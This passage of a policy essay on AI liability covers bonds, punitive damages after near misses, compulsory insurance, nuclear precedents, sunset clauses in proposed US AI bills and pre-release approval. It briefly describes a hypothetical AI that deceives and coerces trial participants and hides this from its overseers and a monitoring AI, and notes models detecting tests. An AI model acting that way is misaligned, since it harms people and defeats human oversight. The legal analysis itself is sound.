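|---|---|---|
| Operators leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Smallest fifth of operators leaving | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of operators leaving | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells left by departing operators | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |

Oil and gas production at the smallest 80 per cent of companies fell by about 5 per cent once they had bonds. Across the industry, the rate at which operators broke state rules fell by about 23 per cent. Small companies broke fewer water protection rules, while large companies broke about as many as before. Many of the small companies with the worst records left the industry, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

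The figures for orphan wells and rule-breaking compare the years before and after the law, so other changes in the industry could have contributed. But the records of large companies in the same state changed little over the same period. Shavell's model predicts this difference, because a company with plenty to lose already has a reason to avoid harm it would have to pay for.

An insurer that pays out on a bond can usually demand the money back from the operator, so the operator still has a reason to be careful. Operators have less reason to be careful under ordinary liability insurance, so the Texas results may make compulsory insurance look better than it is.

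The bonds were also small compared with the cost of cleanup. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000. Plugging ten wells would cost $200,000 to $1.8 million, of which the operator's bond would cover only $25,000. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the state's bill for orphan wells has reached a record $202 million and that taxpayers are bearing a growing share.

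Companies can also pass their liabilities to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American companies often sell low-earning wells, and that the buyers tend to have lower revenue than the sellers. Wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. A law on AI insurance would have to prevent this, perhaps by making the parent company liable too.

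### Punitive damages after a near miss

No company could post a bond large enough to cover the worst harms an AI model might cause. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. In Weil's example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a dangerous new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and they sue.

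Damages would then work as follows:

1. Each participant has suffered $100,000 of harm, so the jury awards $10 million in compensation.
2. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average.
3. The expected harm from that risk is 0.2 per cent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. The jury awards this sum as punitive damages, which gives each participant another $20 million.

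If the catastrophe had happened, nobody could have collected $1 trillion from the developer, and the courts might not have been working. Weil therefore thinks the law can make a developer pay for the risk only after a near miss. He would use ordinary compensation for any harm a company can insure against, and punitive damages for the risk of anything larger. In his AXRP interview, he put the limit of existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, roughly the value American agencies would put on 1,000 lives. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, its limit would rise to that amount.

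Weil's $2 billion is the right amount only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a developer expects to pay $200 million on average for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Courts would have to award $20 billion in each successful lawsuit to correct this, and many developers couldn't pay that either. Weil accepts the general point that damages in the smaller cases must add up to the full cost of the larger risk.

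American law does not allow such awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could seldom prove. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts or legislatures to drop this requirement, and says that state courts have the power to do so. Weil would also put some of the damages into a fund for AI safety. This wouldn't weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm, because the developer pays the same amount whoever receives it.

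### A ratio of 200 to 1

The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional right to due process limits such awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it struck down $2 million in punitive damages for a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW had secretly repainted his new car. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it rejected $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At 9 to 1, the participants in the clinical trial could receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 per cent of what Weil proposes.

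Weil acknowledges that courts dislike high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, but says some precedents support them. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000. Several justices pointed out that the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more if it had succeeded. This reasoning supports Weil's proposal, which also bases the award on harm that could have happened.

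*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and that it may consider only potential harm to the person suing. Nearly all the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the clinical trial lawsuit. A legislature could abolish the malice requirement, but it couldn't override this rule because the rule is constitutional. Weil's proposal therefore probably needs either the Supreme Court to change its mind or a different legal form, such as a charge payable to the government.

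### Whether near misses would be enough

Even if courts allowed them, these awards would deter developers only from risks that are likely to cause smaller accidents first. A model might behave well until it could do enormous damage, or the first terrorist to get useful help from a model might succeed. Weil concedes that developers may take too much risk if they and their insurers don't expect near misses. He sees no strong reason to think near misses will be rare, but offers no evidence that they will be common.

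Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. If the jury in the clinical trial case put the risk at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. At 2 per cent it would be $20 billion. Weil has several answers:

- Regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be.
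- A jury knows more than a regulator did before release, because it has seen how the system failed.
- Each side can call experts, as in other technical cases.
- Juries can make large mistakes as long as they don't lean in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

His last answer works only for developers that can pay the highest awards. If half of all juries found no catastrophic risk and the other half found a risk of 0.4 per cent and awarded $4 billion, the average award would still be $2 billion. But a developer with $3 billion couldn't pay $4 billion when it lost, so it would expect to pay only $1.5 billion. The less predictable juries are, the more often awards will exceed what a company owns.

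Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. After the clinical trial case, a developer could stop its model from recruiting patients without reducing the model's tendency to deceive people. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. A jury would then have to decide both how large that risk was and how closely the accident was connected to it. Weil doubts that such narrow fixes are likely to be a serious problem, but he accepts that they might justify other policies.

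### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover itself couldn't deploy the model. He admits that this partly regulates developers before any harm occurs. For a developer that can't cover itself, an insurer's refusal would have much the same effect as an agency's refusal of a licence. Unlike an agency, though, the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk and loses business if it overestimates it.

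Insurance would also help counter developers' optimism about risk, which liability alone can't correct. Developers would have to pay a premium up front, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. But an insurer has no reason to charge for losses above its policy limit, or for punitive damages it doesn't expect a court to award.

As Shavell's model shows, compulsory insurance can make companies more careless if insurers only sell cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge careful customers less, inspect them, require certain precautions, make them pay the first part of any loss, and fund safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund his research.

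He finds that insurance has most to offer against catastrophes that harm people who aren't the company's customers and so can't pressure it by switching to a competitor. Existing policies cover many ordinary AI accidents, according to the insurance brokers he cites, although more insurers are starting to exclude them. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured because standard policies exclude such things as acts of war and critical infrastructure failures.

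Trout also concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay a claim of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that one company could insure. Several AI startups probably couldn't, though they have grown quickly since he wrote, so more of them may now be able to. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay wasn't the most important problem insurance could correct. He doubts that Sam Altman would run OpenAI much differently even if it had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

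This conclusion is about what insurance can add. Developers still couldn't pay for the worst harms, since a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of every company on Trout's list. He thinks the larger problems are competition, overconfidence, and that rivals benefit from any safety research a company pays for. Weil (2024) agrees in *The limits of liability* that liability alone doesn't solve problems of this last kind. A single insurer for the whole industry could pay for the research and share the results, because it would gain from every accident prevented.

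Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Version he expects to do little | Version he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, which insurers can't exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only an outside insurer with a strong financial rating |

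Under the weaker version, insurers would sell small policies and learn about the risk only from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so no outsider would examine their models. Weil would let developers with enough capital cover themselves, which Trout's version rules out. Self-insurance ensures that victims can collect, but an overconfident developer would still rely on its own opinion of the risk.

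Insurers may not sell enough cover for Trout's preferred version to work. They told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount a year, but he expects most to refuse above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Governments would threaten to make existing insurers provide joint cover if developers didn't form one.

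A mutual would have access to the developers' engineers, and each member would have a reason to watch the others. But it would spread losses among only a few companies, which might all use similar models with the same fault. Its members might also prefer to keep premiums low. Trout warns that under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could profit from keeping industry standards low, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. He therefore recommends combining compulsory insurance with strict liability.

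### What insurers have learned from cyberattacks

The nearest existing market is insurance against cyberattacks, another fast-changing risk that depends on software. Cyber insurers have found it hard to tell which companies are well protected, so they rely heavily on rough indicators such as a company's size and industry. Trout reports that the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect insurers to have similar trouble with frontier AI. A developer that made its model safer would then see little change in its premium, and Shavell found that insurance makes companies careless under those conditions.

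Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover companies that don't take a particular precaution. Some cyber insurers insist that customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Even roughly priced premiums rise as a company expands, so they could discourage developers from deploying risky models too widely.

He also argues that cyber insurers have priced their risks well overall. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to their earlier level. But insurers make money from cyber risk partly by excluding catastrophes and limiting what they will pay. Their profits therefore don't show that insured companies suffer fewer attacks, which is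 what matters for using insurance as regulation.

Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare airport in Chicago then rose more than 275-fold. Trout would require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, but they still couldn't price a threat until someone had thought of it.

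### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring an industry that could cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance, capped their liability and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. It also directed claims to the operator, so insurers didn't have to cover every supplier separately. Amendments in 1975 added a second layer of cover, which all operators must pay into after a serious accident.

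Insurers pooled their money to form what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for riskier ones. Its ratings tend to agree with those of the government's safety regulator. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the accident record as of 1992.

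Some legal scholars have suggested the Act as a model for AI. They want tort law to play a smaller part than Weil does. Weil rejects this model because the cap makes the public bear the risk of the largest accidents. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do the same for a highly capable AI model, so he wants developers to bear the whole risk, which would give them a reason to find out. In his view, the Act makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

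Trout is more willing to accept a cap if it is high enough, because he doubts that developers would take much more care to avoid a loss of $1 trillion than one of many billions. Shavell's model suggests that the effect would differ between companies. If there is a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and liability is capped at $20 billion, a startup worth $20 billion expects to lose $40 million with or without the cap, because it could never have paid more. A company worth $300 billion would expect to lose $600 million without the cap, but only $40 million with it. The cap would therefore most weaken the incentive to take care for the companies that liability could otherwise influence.

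A government could also charge developers for the risk it takes on. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee, based on the risk they create, in return for government cover against catastrophes that no private company will insure. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, they would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) instead proposes catastrophe bonds, which would be sold to private investors. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they would demand more interest from a developer they considered dangerous.

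Either approach would make developers pay for catastrophic risk without waiting for a near miss or a jury verdict. The amount would still depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and there may never be enough accidents to check that estimate.

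## Sunset clauses in AI law

A law that makes developers insure against catastrophe depends on estimates of the danger, which could prove badly wrong within a few years. A legislature can prepare for such mistakes with a sunset clause, which sets a date for the law to expire. The law then lapses unless a majority votes to keep it, so its opponents do not need a majority to repeal it. Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses for this reason. Before renewing an audit requirement, for example, lawmakers would have to consider whether it had reduced any risk.

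### Sunset clauses and related devices

The simplest sunset clauses end a law without any review of how well it worked. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier considers this suitable for emergency laws, such as those passed in a pandemic. Other clauses require an evaluation before legislators vote on renewal, and may set the criteria in advance. A clause can also require more than a simple majority for renewal. If renewal needs 60 votes out of 100, a law that 55 legislators support will expire.

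Legislatures have other ways to make a law provisional. They differ mainly in what happens if the legislature takes no further action.

| Device | If the legislature does nothing more |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends on the set date |
| Sunrise clause | The law takes effect once a stated condition is met |
| Retrospective review | Officials study the law, which stays in force whatever they find |
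| Temporary moratorium | A ban on regulating ends, and governments may regulate again |

Frazier recommends sunrise clauses because agencies often aren't ready to enforce new laws. California's privacy agency, for example, missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed the rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor starting a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one able to take clients. This would avoid imposing a duty that nobody could fulfil, but it would also let a reluctant department postpone the audits indefinitely, because the bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence.

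Retrospective review has an uneven record. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and made very few changes as a result. A later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that 90 per cent led to changes. Some changes were valuable. The Labor Department, for example, expected to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years by adopting the international standard for chemical hazard labels. Frazier infers that statutes probably need correcting about as often as regulations do. But the 90 per cent includes changes that only clarified a rule, and agencies may have reviewed rules they already wanted to change.

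The main precedent for a moratorium comes from spaceflight. In 2004 Congress largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of passengers on commercial spacecraft, except for dangers revealed by a serious incident. The agency still licensed launches, and operators remained liable in tort. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* credits this policy with helping a new industry grow and recommends a similar approach to AI. It also recommends sunset clauses and mandatory reviews for any AI rules that agencies write.

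The spaceflight ban was due to last eight years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2028. One extension came a year after a pilot died in a 2014 test flight. The ban explains less of the industry's success than the International Center for Law & Economics suggests. One of the center's examples is reusable rockets, but these mostly carry satellites and cargo, so passenger safety rules would hardly have affected them.

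### What remains after a law expires

The effect of a sunset clause depends on what it ends.

| What expires | What applies afterwards | Who gains if the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty, such as an audit | Ordinary tort law, and state duties that Congress hasn't preempted | Developers |
| Strict liability | Ordinary negligence and product liability | Developers |
| Liability shield | The ordinary right to sue | Victims |
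| Federal preemption | State laws, including those passed earlier | States that want to regulate |

A legislature worried about AI accidents could make its safety duties permanent and put an end date on any protection it gives developers, while one worried about excessive regulation could do the opposite. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes a "Sunset Section 230 Act", which would repeal the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. After repeal, people who sued a website would still have to prove that it had broken some other law.

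When Congress preempts a state law, the state can't enforce it, but the law stays on the books. The state can enforce the law again once the preemption ends, although it may need time to rebuild the staff and procedures it has given up.

### The case for temporary law

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argued that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. They know little about such risks at first and can decide better after some experience. Fear after a disaster may also lead them to overreact, and a later vote lets them reconsider when they are calmer.

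Roberta Romano made a similar case about finance in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Congress passes major financial laws after crises, before anyone properly understands the causes. She proposed that such laws require reconsideration after a few years and let regulators grant exemptions in the meantime.

Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule to some people for a limited time so that officials can compare them with everyone else. A state could test a rule on AI hiring tools by applying it to half its large employers. Legislators would learn little about frontier developers this way, because there are too few developers to compare.

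An example shows when an end date helps. Suppose an AI law costs companies $4 million a year. If it works, it prevents $6 million of harm a year, for a net gain of $2 million. If it doesn't, it prevents only $1 million, for a net loss of $3 million. Nobody can tell whether it works until it has been in force for three years. The table shows the expected result over ten years.

| What the legislature does after three years | If the law has a 50% chance of working | If it has an 80% chance |
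|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the law is permanent | −$5m | +$10m |
| Renews it only if it works | +$5.5m | +$14.2m |
| Renews it regardless | −$5m | +$10m |
| Drops it if it fails, but renews it only half the time if it works | +$2m | +$8.6m |
| Lets it expire regardless | −$1.5m | +$3m |

A sunset clause can make a doubtful law worth trying if legislators use what they learn from it. It can do harm if the law was probably good already and the legislature is unreliable. In the 80 per cent case, the temporary law does better than the permanent one only if legislators renew a successful law more than about 62 per cent of the time.

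Legislators may also learn very little about catastrophes in three years. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and an audit law halves that chance. The probability of three years without a disaster is about 97 per cent without the law and 98.5 per cent with it, so three such years would provide almost no evidence about whether the audits work. Legislators would need other evidence, such as how many faults auditors found and whether developers repaired them. The argument for learning by experience is much stronger for fraud and other frequent harms.

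### Renewal in practice

American states have tested sunset clauses on a large scale, mainly on their own agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. Colorado's first reviews covered 13 agencies, abolished three small ones, and cost far more than they saved. By 1990, when Richard Kearney published a survey of the results, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews had taken a lot of time and money and closed few agencies.

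Texas has had more success. Since 1977, a permanent commission with its own staff has reviewed state agencies, usually every 12 years, and reported to the legislature before it votes on whether to renew them. About 130 agencies are on the commission's schedule, and the legislature has abolished or merged more than 80 over the years. Even so, in 2017 a dispute over unrelated bills blocked the renewal of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to keep it open.

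Temporary laws that bind companies or grant powers have had varied fates. The examples below are well known and aren't a representative sample.

| Temporary law | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research tax credit (1981) | About 4 years | Congress extended it more than a dozen times, then made it permanent in 2015 |
| Federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons (1994) | 10 years | It expired in 2004 |
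| Federal ban on new state taxes on internet access (1998) | 3 years | Congress extended it several times, then made it permanent in 2016 |
| Patriot Act surveillance powers (2001) | About 4 years | Congress made 14 of the 16 temporary provisions permanent in 2006 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Almost 10 years | It lapsed for six weeks in 2025 |
| Utah's AI Policy Act (2024) | 1 year | Utah narrowed it and extended it to July 2027 |

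In most of these cases, the outcome at the deadline seems to have depended more on who wanted renewal than on any evaluation. Companies wanted the research credit and the tax ban renewed, and Congress renewed them. The weapons ban had determined opponents, who only needed Congress to do nothing for the ban to expire.

Rebecca Kysar, a scholar of tax law, explains in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) why lawmakers may like this arrangement. An end date makes a tax cut look cheaper in official budget forecasts, so a bill can pass that would otherwise break budget rules. It also brings lobbyists back with campaign contributions whenever a renewal is due. Gersen answers the general worry about lobbying by arguing that an interest group should pay less for a benefit that lasts only a few years, so temporary law need not increase total spending on lobbying.

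A sunset clause can also win votes for a poor bill. Frazier warns that sponsors may promise doubters a thorough review that never takes place. With AI, opponents of regulation might accept a burdensome law because it is temporary, while safety advocates might accept a weak one, hoping to strengthen it later.

The lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shows how a useful law can expire by accident. The Act protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, though few people had decided it was a mistake. Congress revived it in mid-November for less than three months. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were still helping to hold up a long-term renewal.

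Utah provides the most direct evidence on sunset clauses in AI law. Its 2024 law on disclosing the use of generative AI was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators used the deadline to revise it, roughly as supporters of sunset clauses hope. For example, licensed professionals now had to disclose AI use without being asked only in high-risk interactions. But the law had been in force for less than a year, which was hardly long enough to tell whether disclosure protected anyone.

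End dates also make planning harder. Suppose a developer can meet a testing requirement by building a laboratory for $30 million or by paying outside testers $12 million a year. It will build the laboratory only if it expects the requirement to last more than two and a half years. Frazier thinks clear criteria for renewal would reduce uncertainty about how long the requirement will last. Ranchordás points out that permanent laws can change without warning, whereas companies know a sunset date in advance.

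### The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act contained the most ambitious sunset clauses proposed for AI. It would have moved rules on model development to the federal government, with its preemption of state laws ending after three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents this as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged on this issue".

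The limit was partly a response to earlier failures. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Supporters of preemption often cite the 1998 ban on internet access taxes as a precedent. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, objects that the tax ban covered one well-defined activity and had an end date, unlike the broad AI moratorium. However, the tax ban, which initially restricted the states for three years, later became permanent.

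The draft's safety duties were temporary too. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that the transparency and audit requirements would have expired after three years, although the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions an end date only for the preemption. According to the Cato Institute, the provisions on the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have licensed the auditors, would have expired after three years as well. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the sponsors nevertheless spoke of policy that was "built to last".

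The Cato Institute considers this perhaps the draft's greatest weakness. Congress would have created a complicated system that began to shut down almost as soon as it was working. Audits would have started a year after the law passed and taken place twice a year, leaving time for about four rounds before the end date. Legislators might have had results from only three when they voted on renewal. The Center's budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, but only for 2027 to 2029. Engineers might hesitate to leave well-paid jobs for an agency that could close in three years, and audit firms might hesitate to train staff.

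Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that government expertise takes years to build and that the United States may suddenly need it, which is another reason to make the agency permanent. Congress could have kept the Center and set an end date only for particular rules. The draft already set different time limits for different purposes, since it would have extended the cybersecurity law to 2035.

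If every part had expired together, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become enforceable again, so developers would still have had safety duties. The greater danger was that Congress might renew only the preemption. Developers would have lobbied to keep it, but they had less reason to defend duties that cost them money. Congress could have added a short extension of the preemption to an urgent spending bill and let the duties lapse, leaving no state or federal rules on frontier safety in force. A clause ending the preemption whenever the federal duties ended would have prevented this.

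Bullock also worried that the preemption would, in the meantime, block laws that the states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI could be far more dangerous and voters more willing to regulate it. He feared that a framework designed for 2026 might then last indefinitely, because Congress finds it much harder than the states to pass new AI laws.

The sponsors dropped the sunset clause from their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, so neither its safety duties nor its preemption would expire. But the bill preempts less state law. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but could still pass laws to protect children, for example. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the preemption clause as aimed at existing frontier safety statutes and closely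 related ones. This is closer to the narrow preemption that Bullock wanted, but states would have no set date for regaining their powers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

### Ten doublings in three years

Three years gives an agency little time, though AI can change a great deal in that period. In November 2026 the research group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and most of its tasks involve software. The table shows how much task length would grow before laws of different durations expired if that pace continued.

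| Length of the law | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | About 3-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 10-fold |
| 2 years | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| 3 years | 10 | About 1,000-fold |

The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would bring that to more than 13 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last long enough for that, but even if the doubling time slowed to seven months, task length would grow about 35-fold in three years.

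Thousandfold growth would make some laws more out of date than others. A duty to report serious accidents could work as well in 2029 as in 2026, but a prescribed test for a particular skill could be useless within months. Shortening the law's term would not solve the problem. To keep growth between reviews within tenfold, Congress would have to reconsider the law every year, and it failed to renew an uncontroversial cybersecurity law on time even with a decade's notice. Yearly deadlines would also discourage companies from making long-term investments in safety.

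A legislature can instead let an agency update the details. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its requirements for developers' safety plans at least once a year. It would review the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

However, the department could only raise these thresholds, even though the bill directs it to consider improvements in efficiency. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, as the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 suggests they could, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. Delegation also carries a legal risk because, as Bullock notes, courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Congress would therefore need to explicitly grant the power to lower a threshold.

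The FRONTIER Act sets short end dates for emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. Frequent renewal is practical here because one official decides about one model, without a vote in Congress.

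Automatic triggers are another way for laws to keep up with AI. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only if AI has particular consequences. For example, heavy job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits, which could rise with unemployment. For models themselves, the trigger could be a score on a capability test. Once models reached that score, developers might have to stop training them on research about human psychological weaknesses. Some developers have already made similar voluntary promises, but Skladany objects that these don't bind every company and carry no penalties.

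A trigger can respond to events faster than Congress can. Skladany also argues that companies could plan for such laws more easily because they would know in advance what each development would trigger. But he says legislators could change the laws at any time, which makes the promise of stability less convincing.

Choosing what to measure is harder. A legislature that can't foresee how people will use AI may also choose the wrong test, and models may soon score so highly on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers who run their own tests could avoid the trigger by testing badly. Officials might agree that unemployment had risen but disagree about how much of the rise AI had caused. An independent evaluator who could replace an outdated test would help with the first two problems, but the trigger would no longer be fully automatic.

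Rapid progress in AI is therefore a better reason to delegate updates to the rules and choose triggers well than to make laws expire very quickly. Sunset clauses are more useful for political choices that legislators can sensibly revisit every few years, such as whether to preempt state law or protect a company from lawsuits.

### Harm that appears after the law has ended

A liability rule can expire before the harm it was meant to prevent occurs. Suppose strict liability for AI developers ends on 31 December 2029. A developer releases a model's weights at the start of that year and expects them to cause $10 million of harm a year for four years. A $15 million precaution would halve the harm. The developer already takes as much care as a court would require under negligence, so it expects to pay nothing for harm that occurs after strict liability ends.

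| Which harm the temporary law covers | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurs before the law ends | $5m | No |
| All harm from models released before the law ends | $20m | Yes |

The first version weakens as the end date approaches, because it covers less and less of the harm a new model might cause. The second keeps its full effect until the last day, but gives developers a reason to delay risky releases until it expires. It also has to specify what happens when a developer updates an old model.

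Under general federal law, the expiry of a temporary statute doesn't cancel a liability already incurred under it, unless the statute provides otherwise. A victim injured while the law was in force could therefore still sue after it expired, if the ordinary time limit for lawsuits allowed it. If a model was released before the law expired but injured someone afterward, a court would have to decide whether the developer incurred the liability when it released the model or when the harm occurred. Tort claims usually require an injury, so the developer would have a strong argument that it had incurred no liability before the law expired. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the law continues to apply to models released while it was in force.

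Liability shields need similar provisions. When the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed in 2025, companies kept their protection for information they had already shared, because the original Act provided for this. The Great American AI Act would have protected licensed auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Without a similar provision, an auditor could have been sued in 2031, after that protection ended, over work it did in 2029. Auditors might then have refused new clients as the end date approached, leaving developers unable to comply in the law's final months.

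## How legal scholars compare and combine the designs

The draft Great American AI Act would have required audits and protected the auditors from lawsuits, so it mixed regulation before release with a limit on liability. Most legal scholars who compare the designs also recommend a mixture, but they disagree about which part to rely on most and what a developer should get in return for passing an inspection.

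### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compared what legislatures, agencies and courts each do well. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy, so they should set the goals, but their members have little technical expertise. Agencies can hire specialists, study a whole industry and act before anyone is hurt. Courts are good at finding out what happened in one case and making the responsible party pay, but they have to wait for somebody to sue. People sue to win compensation, whether or not their case would produce a sensible rule for everyone else.

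Scherer doubted that any agency could police AI development directly. He expected projects to need little visible infrastructure, involve people scattered across many places, and combine components that different companies had designed separately. Frontier models have turned out to be easier to find than he expected, because training one takes very large data centres that few companies can afford. His doubts apply better to deployers and to people who alter published weights.

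### Approval before training or release

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, was more confident in agencies. He compared complex algorithms to medicines, whose benefits and dangers are hard to predict without trials. He thought courts would struggle to measure an algorithm's responsibility for a harm, trace the harm to its source and decide which person should answer for it. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous they were and set standards for them. The agency could require proof that the most dangerous algorithms were safe and effective before anyone sold them.

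Unlike a medicine, which is tested against a particular disease, a frontier model has no single use for which a trial could show that it works. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, therefore asks mainly for evidence of safety, and only from the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards.

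Approval before training would cover models that are used internally or stolen, which approval at release would miss. But the regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to judge the developer's security and plans.

Salvador lists five difficulties. Companies might deploy models without permission, and regulators would have to define when a model was ready. Experiments on models would have to become reliable. The system would also need ways to exempt safe models and limit paperwork. Making experiments reliable seems hardest, since models can often detect when they are being tested.

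### Liability in place of Europe's risk rules

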